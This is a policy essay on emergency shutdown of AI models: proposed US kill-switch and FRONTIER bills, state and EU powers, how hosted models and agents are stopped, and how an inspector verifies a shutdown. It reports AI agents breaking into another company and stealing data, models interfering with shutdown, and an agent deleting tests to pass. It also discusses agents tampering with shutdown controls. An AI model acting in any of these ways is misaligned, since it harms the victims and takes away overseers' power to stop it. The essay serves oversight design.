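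Critical services face an especially awkward choice between a faulty model and no model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers keep a list of essential customers who retain access when others lose it. In their computing-power scenario, though, those customers still get wrong answers to about 15% of their requests. An ambulance service might prefer no answer to a wrong one. It would be better off with another company's model or a procedure its staff can follow without AI. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) similarly warns that businesses will need a redundant system if the government can take their model offline. A second supplier protects them from a fault in one company's model, but it costs more, and they have to maintain both systems.

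### What a law would need to specify

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no maximum recovery time and does not require drills. It would have the Secretary publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. The White House has also told AI companies to report and correct security incidents, according to PYMNTS's *White House Says All AI Companies Must Report Security Incidents* (2026). This is executive action rather than a statute, and a duty to correct incidents would be weak without a deadline.

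California's rules for driverless cars let emergency officials send a company an electronic request to move its fleet out of an area, or keep it away, within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars don't comply. Two minutes is realistic for redirecting a car but probably too short for replacing a large model, so an AI law would need more than one time limit.

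A regulator could set one time limit for containment (stopping further harm) and another for recovery (giving customers a working service). It might allow 15 minutes to block an account or disable a tool and eight hours to restore an earlier version. OpenAI would have missed the second limit in April 2025, when its rollback took about 24 hours. These limits are illustrative, and drills would show what companies can achieve without causing outages. The clock should start when a trigger fires, because otherwise a company could meet the limit by delaying its decision.

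A useful drill would move real customers to the older version at a busy hour, because a rehearsal without traffic wouldn't reveal a shortage of servers. The company might move 5% of users every three months and a much larger share once a year, and report the times and failures to the regulator. Safety-critical customers would take part using their own fallback plans. Drills would cause some disruption, but the company could warn customers first, which it can't do in an emergency.

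The law should also make companies keep at least one earlier version that they can run at full scale, and retest it when they discover a new kind of fault. Without retesting, a company could comply by keeping a version that was no longer safe to use. A named person would need the authority to start a rollback at any hour.

For agents, the rollback requirement would also have to cover their actions. Developers could keep logs that make database changes reversible, and customers could hold risky payments for longer than it usually takes to detect and contain a fault. If a company needs three hours to do both, it shouldn't let an agent make a large payment that becomes final within one hour.

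## Who could order a shutdown, and on what grounds?

Congress has never passed a law specifically to let officials shut down a dangerous AI model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had to rely on an export-control power to get Anthropic's newest models withdrawn. Two House bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would create a dedicated power. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after something has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) would let the Secretary of Commerce act when a catastrophe looks close.

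Neither bill is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The July wording is still the most detailed starting point available for next year's drafts.

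### The AI Kill Switch Act: after an incident

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after a "covered incident". The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
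- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is very broad. If a programmer asks a coding agent to make software pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, it has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, and an official could call that a covered incident. The main restraint is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a shutdown over a few deleted tests would be hard to defend.

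The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The order could require the company to stop inference, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. The company would then have to preserve the model weights and the records of what the system did, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. A shutdown under this bill would stop the model from running but preserve it, which is sensible if investigators need to find out what happened.

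Once the company confirms a shutdown, the Secretary must verify it through an audit, the system's own data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. This requirement is a strength because a company could cut off its customers and quietly keep the model running for its own staff.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no end date for the order and no test for lifting it. Even a company that had fixed the fault would have to wait for the Secretary to choose to lift the order or for the court to rule.

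The bill's exception for technical defects could undermine the whole scheme. A "technical defect" that leads to a violation doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report, but the exception also covers emergency orders. A company whose kill switch failed when the order arrived could argue that it had broken no rule if it fixed the switch within 30 days. At the maximum fine of $20 million a day, it could avoid up to $600 million in penalties for the failure the bill is meant to prevent. Congress could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the exception.

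### The FRONTIER Act: before the harm

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives text of the July FRONTIER Act does not require an incident. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm has to exceed the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in a single incident, and to come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
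- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

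Suppose the Secretary serves an interim order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If the developer asks on 2 March and the decision comes on 1 April, the order lapses on 8 April unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding on the current facts. Every order must state what would end it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The developer can apply for release at any point and must get an answer within 14 days.

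These orders could be much broader than those under the AI Kill Switch Act. They could cover training and internal use as well as public release, and the Secretary could limit an order to certain users or purposes. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by distilling the model into a new one. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer break it, which might include a cloud company.

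However, Section 8 has no equivalent of the Kill Switch Act's audit and doesn't require developers to build in advance a way to stop their models, so a developer could receive a lawful order and be unable to carry it out.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July version) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | House bill | House bill |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
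| Trigger | A covered incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Scope | Running the system and access to it; training not mentioned | Training, release and internal use, plus derived models |
| Duration | No end date | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Appeal to the department | Request within 48 hours, answer within 5 days | Request within 10 days, decision within 30 days |
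| Appeal to a court | Petition within 60 days of the order | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Verification | Mandatory audit or inspection | None specified |
| Maximum civil penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
| Criminal penalty | None | Up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both |
| Duty to build a shutdown capability | Yes | No |

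### Four hard cases

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and stole private data and test solutions. The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold is suitable for such an incident, but it is unclear whether the act's exemption for structured testing covers this one. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no such exemption, and the agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But officials would also have needed to show that mass casualties or damage on the scale of $1 billion was imminent. The theft falls well short of that, so this threshold is probably too high.

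Officials might also have heard about the break-in too late. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged the break-in on 19 July, so a report would have been due on 3 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded to the episode by pushing to add containment language to that bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

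The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to a laboratory that spends $3 billion on computing and sells nothing, because it covers a company only if the company offers the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security could order OpenAI to stop an unreleased model, since OpenAI qualifies through its other products, but it could not give this laboratory the same order even if the laboratory's model escaped. The FRONTIER Act would cover the laboratory once it started a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. That bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used" in commerce, which could be read to exclude an unfinished model. A court would probably reject that reading, because section 8 expressly lets the Secretary suspend development.

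In the third case, testers find that a model on public sale can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to have used it that way. Homeland Security could do nothing, because there has been no incident. Whether Commerce could act depends on how a court reads "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. Read literally, this means Commerce could act on the test results alone, because the risk is already present even if the deaths are years away. The developer would reply that on this reading every catastrophic risk is imminent and the word adds nothing. That reply seems strong, and if a court accepted it, the FRONTIER Act would protect the public from biological weapons much less than its sponsors presumably want.

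Anthropic's draft bill has the same problem with imminence. It would, however, require an outside evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, Bot Mutiny reports, citing Politico.

In the last case, a criminal gang uses a hosted model to attack a chain of hospitals and causes $300 million in damage. The damage is too small for the FRONTIER Act to apply unless a much larger attack is on the way. It exceeds the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, but that bill also requires the system's conduct to be "unintended by a developer or operator". The developer didn't intend the attack, but the gang did, and the bill doesn't define "operator". If the gang counts as one, the developer could argue that the bill doesn't apply. Congress should settle this, since deliberate misuse is one of the more likely reasons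 for wanting a model stopped.

### Would a large developer pay the fine and carry on?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing, or about $185 million a day. The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine for defying an order is about 11% of one day's revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single violation is about 5%.

Suppose an order covers a model that brings in 40% of a company's revenue, or $74 million a day. If the company ignored the order and paid a fine of $20 million a day, it would keep $54 million a day before running costs, so defiance could make financial sense. For the smallest company the Kill Switch Act covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A flat fine could therefore ruin the smallest covered companies while remaining affordable for the largest, which have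 the most capable models. A fine set as a share of revenue would burden large and small companies more evenly.

Both bills provide for court orders as well as fines. The Attorney General could seek an order, and a company that ignored it would risk being held in contempt. The FRONTIER Act makes orders easier to get by requiring the judge to issue one once the government shows a violation, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Its prison terms probably matter most, because executives would have to serve them personally, whereas a company can budget for a fine. Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June also threatened criminal charges, and the company complied within hours while publicly disagreeing.

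### What the newer proposals change

The sponsors of the three federal proposals from late 2026 have been less specific about emergency orders than the July bills were.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the government targeted emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. It would also impose civil penalties for violations and, like the July FRONTIER Act, let officials act before anyone was hurt. Hashim and colleagues describe a timetable under which this power would take effect well before the draft's binding safety standards, so the Commerce Secretary could at first halt a model without any standards to judge it against.

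*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the consultancy-style site Bureau of AI, objects that whoever holds the power will have to judge under pressure what counts as "serious and immediate danger" or similar phrases. That is true of most emergency laws, and a precise list would miss dangers nobody had thought of. A sensible compromise would be to keep the general phrase and add examples that officials must treat as emergencies, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server.

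The changes that Bureau of AI describes in Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a House proposal, mostly concern information. They would add civil penalties for near misses, widen incident reporting to cover deception by models and threats to critical infrastructure, and reportedly guarantee licensed auditors embedded access to companies. These changes could make an emergency power more useful, because the Secretary can't act on a danger that only the company knows about. But companies might respond to penalties for near misses by recording fewer of them, so the penalty should be for failing to report a near miss, not for having one.

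Under the licensing system in Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, officials could keep a model off the market by withholding approval, without an emergency finding. They would still need a separate power over models that turned out to be dangerous after approval, and over models that companies used internally while waiting for it.

### California's shutdown duty, then and now

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown." The shutdown would have covered training and every copy or derivative under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions in which it would shut the model down, and to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have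 needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it did not give any official the power to order a shutdown. The developer would have made that decision, and the state's attorney general could have sued if the developer broke the law. The July FRONTIER Act creates an official with that power but does not require developers to have a shutdown capability. The AI Kill Switch Act includes both the power and the requirement, which is its main advantage over the other two.

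On 18 November 2026, Newsom's administration published non-binding recommendations on AI. According to Bureau of AI's summary, they would give the state the power it now lacks to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They also call for verified plans for containing risks, independent testing at every stage, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. The governor-elect has promised to work with legislators on the recommendations from January.

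Legislators began sooner than that. On the first day of their new session in December, they introduced a series of AI bills, including some on recursive self-improvement and on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). One of the bills, SB 27, would cap AI research. Unlike an emergency order, the cap would apply all the time, so officials wouldn't have to recognise a crisis as it develops, but it would also restrict companies in years without one. A state could reasonably want both, using the cap to slow the arrival of new dangers and the order to deal with any that still emerge.

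Congress could still override these bills. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would impose a three-year block on state laws about the development of AI models. The July FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, is narrower. It would block state transparency, auditing and reporting duties, which don't obviously include a state power to halt a model in an emergency.

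### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. This power has applied since 2 August 2026. This is formally a request, but a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

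The European fine of 3% would be about $2 billion for a company earning $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year. Homeland Security would have to impose its maximum daily fine for 102 days to reach the same amount. Because the European fine is a percentage, it grows with the company, as a good deterrent should.

Article 93 is less suited to an emergency. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments instead, and before imposing a fine it must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. This procedure suits a provider that has neglected its paperwork or risk assessments, but it would be slow against a model that was already attacking hospitals. The power also covers only the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and lawfully keep running it in California.

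### Speed against error and abuse

In some emergencies, there is no time to go to court before acting. If an AI agent is breaking into one company after another, an official has to be able to act immediately and justify the decision later, which both July bills allow. Anthropic's draft would be dangerously slow in that situation because the government would have to win in court before restricting a model.

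Few of the likely cases are that urgent, however, and an official who acts quickly will sometimes be wrong. The June dispute over Fable 5 was about whether a jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get from weaker models. Experts can settle that sort of question in a week, but not in an hour. If a mistaken provisional order lasted the full 45 days and stopped the model that earns $74 million a day, its developer could lose as much as $3.3 billion in sales, though customers who moved to its older models would reduce the loss. Neither Section 8 nor the AI Kill Switch Act offers compensation for a mistaken order.

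The FRONTIER Act would do more than the Kill Switch Act to expose mistaken orders. The Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind an order and prove at the hearing that adequate evidence supported it. Final orders would be public, apart from justified redactions, and Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress but set no deadline, and a company asking for reconsideration would have no right to see the evidence.

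Yet the FRONTIER Act also contains the provision most open to political abuse. No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, unless the developer claimed that the law itself or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could issue a provisional order just before a major launch, let it run for 45 days and never issue a final one, and no judge would rule on whether the evidence was good enough. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but 45 days is a long time when competitors release new models every few weeks. The limit on court review also weakens the bill's defence under *Freedman v. Maryland*, which requires prompt review where it applies.

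A better model is the temporary restraining order. When a federal judge issues one without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. Congress could set the same time limit for emergency AI orders. The Secretary would act alone on the first day and give written reasons, and the order would lapse after two weeks unless a judge, who could see classified evidence in private, agreed to extend it. The government could act just as quickly, and a company facing a baseless order would lose two weeks instead of six.

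Section 8 would also limit improvised orders like the one in June, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This protection would depend on officials stating their grounds. Commerce gave Anthropic no explanation in June, and a future Secretary could avoid section 8 by citing some other concern, such as foreign access to sensitive technology. The clause also conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would need to mention section 8 but does not. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order that rested largely on imminent catastrophic risk, though adding one sentence would fix the conflict.

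Officials can also abuse an emergency power by not using it. Under both bills the Secretary "may" issue an order, so nobody could compel a Secretary who was friendly with a company's owners to act against its model. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would also prevent any other federal agency from stepping in on the same ground if Commerce did nothing. Passing both bills would give two departments the power, but both answer to the same president. A state power like the one California is considering would be a more independent backstop, though it would give another set of politicians the chance to stop a model for bad reasons. It would need the same deadlines and court review.

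## Can a company reliably switch off a model it runs?

A developer can switch off a model most easily when it runs only in data centres that the developer owns or rents, because customers have no copy of the weights. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off customers' access to two such models in one evening. It would be harder to stop everything that customers' agents had already started, and to prove that the model was off.

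### The evening of 12 June

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is unusually well documented. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a company source said officials phoned at 1 pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The company kept them running until the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Websites that keep copies of companies' status notices recorded what followed (IsDown, 2026; Pingoru, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026; Pulsetic, *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596*, 2026).

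| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials phone Anthropic |
| 5:21 pm | Commerce's letter arrives |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company that resells the models, says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable |
| 11:04 pm | Notion, a maker of office software, says it has disabled Fable in its product |

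The Anthropic and Notion notices don't include a time zone. If their times are in Coordinated Universal Time, Anthropic's first notice came three and a half hours after the letter, and customers lost access about an hour later. Anthropic's executives also spoke with officials that day, so the decision probably took longer than the technical work.

### From the alarm to the last server

A shutdown starts when a person or monitoring software notices a problem. An agent may drift from its task through a series of steps that each look reasonable. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds, the average warning is 37 seconds, which is too short for a person to read the alert and investigate. The monitor therefore has to be able to pause the agent automatically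 and then call someone.

The company also has to recognise the agent as its own. Hugging Face stopped the July break-in on its systems without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took another four days to trace the activity to its own agents.

Next, someone has to choose what to stop. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that a company or its suppliers could disconnect anything from a single chip to a whole data centre. They list questions to answer before giving the order, including which measure would end the incident with the least disruption, who controls it and how to reach them. A company that hasn't worked out whom to contact and how in advance could spend the first hour of the incident finding out.

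A company can usually stop new requests to a model quickly. Requests pass through a gateway, a program that receives each one and sends it to a server, and engineers can set the gateway to reject requests for that model. However, requests could still reach the model through a route that bypasses the gateway, such as an internal tool or a forgotten old test version.

Sessions already running need separate treatment, because a server may continue processing a request it accepted before the cut-off. On 12 June, running sessions began to fail while new requests fell back to another model, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). Automatic replacement lets customers keep working, but a half-finished job could also pass to a weaker model that can't handle it.

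GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, had no automatic replacement for Fable. Its incident record, *2026-06-13* (2026), describes sustained errors in its agent service until engineers removed Fable from the software. In *Tech Things*, the programmer theahura (2026) describes checking his login and then starting to look for a fault in his own program, until a friend told him that the government had banned the model. A clear error message would have spared him the search, and it would matter much more to a hospital.

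The company must then revoke agents' credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let them use other systems. Perez explains that when a model sends an email, it only produces a request, which an ordinary program with access to the account carries out. If the company stops the model but leaves the credentials valid, that program may keep carrying out instructions it has already received.

Often the customer issued those keys, so the developer can't revoke them. One remedy is keys that expire after 15 minutes unless a central service renews them. When the company stops renewing them, every agent loses access within 15 minutes, including agents that nobody listed. But a fault in the renewal service would also stop every agent.

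Resellers add another delay. AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's, and Notion followed about an hour and a half later. A contract could require resellers to cut off a model within a set time and have someone on call at night.

A government installation may have no connection to outside networks, so the developer can't send a shutdown command. Someone on site must stop the model, and the developer's staff may not be allowed in to confirm that it has stopped. The software could require a new authorisation code every week and stop without one. A defence agency would have good reason to refuse that design, since a late code or a dispute with the company could disable the model during an operation.

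Preserving evidence can slow a shutdown. Cutting power to a server erases its working memory, so engineers should first isolate the server from the network and copy the memory. Older records may already be gone. Anthropic required Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, but some problems take longer to surface. The company's January test incident, for example, did not come to light until August.

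### Stopping an agent halfway through a job

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent manages an online pharmacy's computers. At 1:00 one night, the agent begins copying 600,000 prescription records to a new database at 5,000 a minute. The copying should finish at 3:00, so the agent schedules the deletion of the old database for 4:00. It has also taken 20 of the pharmacy's 100 servers offline for a security update and asked an agent on another company's service to text patients about the change. At 2:12, the developer of the model that runs the pharmacy's agent shuts the model down.

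The agent has copied 360,000 records by then. An ordinary scheduling program that doesn't need the model will still erase the old database at 4:00, including 240,000 records that exist nowhere else. The texting agent uses a different model and keeps running. The remaining 80 servers can handle the night's orders, but the pharmacy will need 90 servers from 8:00.

A safe stopping state is one in which the agent can take no further action, nothing it has set up will cause harm later, and people or ordinary software can take over the service. The pharmacy reaches that state once it has cancelled the deletion, stopped the text messages and confirmed that its website still uses the old database. That state lasts only until 8:00, and staff must bring back at least ten servers by then.

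The developer can't do most of this, because it can't see the pharmacy's scheduled jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. That might be the customer, the platform or both. Here the pharmacy has less than two hours, so it needs an immediate warning from the developer and a complete list of what the agent set up. The pharmacy could require every scheduled job and sub-agent to get its key from a register the agent can't edit. Staff could then cancel all of them with one command, provided the outside texting service also honoured the register.

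Another option is to let the agent finish copying, which would take 48 more minutes. That would be sensible if the developer were withdrawing the model over a legal dispute, but reckless if it suspected the agent was corrupting records. An order should therefore specify whether agents may finish their work. If they may not, ordinary software must bring the service to a safe state, because nobody should rely on a suspect agent to choose when to stop.

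Some physical processes are dangerous to stop abruptly. In a chemical plant, cutting the power can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators shut the equipment down in a fixed order. Perez notes that machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and making a controlled stop. An agent that runs such a plant would have to hand control to a conventional system before losing access, and an operator without one shouldn't let an agent run the plant.

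The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems in a "safe state". Perez objects that the Act leaves open what counts as safe and who may order the halt.

### Keeping the switch out of the model's reach

In experiments, some leading models have interfered with shutdown in some situations, though *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the models in one major study showed little sign of this. Real-world cases also seem rare. Perez found only two among 1,213 reported AI incidents, one of them involving a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

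Even if models rarely resist shutdown, a company shouldn't depend on the model to comply. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends shutdown controls that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. In practice, the controls should run on separate machines under separate administrator accounts, and the agent should not be able to create new credentials or start servers that the controls don't cover.

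This separation is harder to maintain if the company uses its own models to look after its servers. An agent with permission to repair any program in the data centre could also alter the shutdown software. The company would have to let only human engineers change that software and accept slower repairs.

Separation also has to cover groups of agents. About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages before the July break-in, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Perez. Stopping them one at a time would have left the others running, so a useful switch would cut off the whole group's computing power or network access.

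### Why a company might hesitate

A company with a working switch may still not want to use it. A model that earns $74 million a day brings in about $3 million an hour. If each serious alarm leads to an hour's pause and only one in 50 is real, the company gives up about $150 million in sales for each real danger it catches. The actual loss would be smaller, because customers would make some of the interrupted requests later. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will wait for stronger evidence than the public would want.

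In June, Anthropic had another reason to keep its newest models on sale. Kahn reports that earlier that month the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

The company may also have been right to doubt the evidence. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked only the kind of questions normal defenders ask. Even so, a short pause would have been a way to settle the question with little disruption, although Anthropic might reasonably have feared setting a precedent for pausing over every minor jailbreak.

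Customers who depend on a model add to the pressure to keep it running. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. During an incident that lasted almost 19 days, Notion had Claude Opus 4.8 as a substitute for Fable in its custom agents. If more customers can switch like this, a developer will find it easier to withdraw a model it has doubts about.

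A shutdown could also be delayed if only the chief executive had the authority to order it. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that White House officials waited about an hour and a quarter for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take their call. An engineer on night duty might face the same wait. A better rule would let that engineer pause a model alone, require a senior manager to review the pause within an hour, and keep the model off if the manager didn't answer. OpenAI also makes stopping the default during testing if no one dismisses a severe alert within 30 minutes.

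People often fail to stop something even when stopping it is simple. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but they are consistent with the case for shutdown drills, which would give staff practice at stopping a profitable service.

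### How someone could misuse the switch

A shutdown system is an attractive target for attackers because one command can disable a service that millions of people use. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later called Triton, built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker who controlled an AI company's switch could cause an outage or, more dangerously, prevent a shutdown while the company believed the switch still worked.

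An attacker may be able to shut a model down without breaking in, by impersonating its owner. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A switch therefore has to check who is giving the order, but elaborate checks delay the shutdown in a real emergency.

A company could reconcile the two by letting one authorised employee pause a model but requiring two people with separate physical keys to restart it or delete its weights. A thief with one key could then cause an outage but could not delete the model or restart one that the company had stopped.

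A government could also misuse the switch, as some critics of the June order suspected. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) describes a choice between companies with huge commercial incentives and governments that might make secretive decisions.

It seems safer for officials to order a shutdown, the company to carry it out, and an inspector to check it than for officials to have their own technical switch. Some people favor a government switch because a company may be slow to shut down a model when doing so costs it money. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would still rely on companies' cooperation. But a government switch connected to every developer would let one intruder disable all their models, and no company could question a forged order first.

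### What developers have published

Public documents say little about how developers would stop a running model. Perez found that none of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provides for halting a model already in operation, although all three commit the companies to delaying or withholding development or release in some circumstances. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard does allow for halting or discontinuing a system, but it has no legal force. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents that Perez also cites, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and most developers had disclosed almost nothing about stop features.

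No leading developer appears to have published the results of a full shutdown drill, so outsiders can't tell how long a shutdown would take or which routes to the model it would miss. A company may have shutdown procedures that it keeps private, partly to avoid helping attackers, and Anthropic evidently had some way to withdraw Fable. In July 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) noted that developers had no legal duty to maintain a working ability to intervene.

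Perez's incident records suggest that there is often no way to stop an agent. Nobody stopped the AI system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents. In 35 cases involving agentic systems, a way to stop the system would have been possible but did not exist, and in 30 of those the missing part was technical. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about hosted models.

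### How an inspector could check

The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to verify a shutdown, but the U.S. House text doesn't specify what they should look for. An inspector would need several checks because any single check can miss something.

| Check | What it can show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Send requests through every public route, including resellers | Whether customers have lost access | Use inside the company |
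| Read gateway and credential logs | Whether requests or agents' actions continued after the cut-off | Traffic that bypasses the gateway, and altered logs |
| Measure chip and power use | Whether computing fell sharply | A hidden model, if other work keeps the chips busy |
| Examine servers chosen at random | Whether those servers have the weights loaded | A model on a few servers, or on servers missing from the list |
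| Encrypt the stored weights and lock away the key | Whether anyone can load the preserved copy | Unencrypted copies that someone made earlier |

Random inspection works well against large-scale cheating. If a company with 10,000 servers secretly kept the model running on 200 of them, an inspector who examined 150 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

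If the company used only ten servers, which could be enough to run a large model for a small team, the chance would fall to about 14%. An inspector can therefore confirm with some confidence that a commercial service has stopped, but would need logs, control of the encryption key and perhaps a whistleblower to rule out private use.

The bill requires a company to preserve the weights, so the inspector also has to make sure nobody restarts the model. The company and the regulator could each hold half of the encryption key, so neither could load the weights alone. Engineers could still run any copy that had left the company's servers before the shutdown.

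## What can be done about copies the developer does not control?

A model's weights are files that run on any suitable computer without contacting the developer. In June 2026 Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because it and its resellers hosted the model. If it had published the weights, the Commerce Department's letter would have shut down Anthropic's own service but no other copies.

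The two July House bills don't solve this problem, because both put their main duties on developers, and a developer can't cut off the users of a copy on someone else's server. Someone who runs a downloaded model and isn't helping the developer evade an order would probably fall outside both bills.

### Three ways to lose control of a copy

| Case | Who can still act | What they can reach | What they would miss |
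|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Download sites, cloud companies and the developer | New downloads, hosted services and future versions | Private copies, and models that users have retrained from them |
| Stolen weights | The developer, police, intelligence agencies and cloud companies | The thief's servers, if investigators find them | Copies the thief has hidden, sold or published |
| Model run abroad | The government there, and other governments through trade | The operator's servers, or its supply of new chips and foreign cloud services | For governments elsewhere, chips the operator already owns |

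Published weights spread quickly. Amazon offers a 626-gigabyte version of Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. The download takes about 83 minutes over a gigabit connection. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to obey the letter in June. Officials acting just as fast against Ergo would have been too late to stop anyone who started downloading at once.

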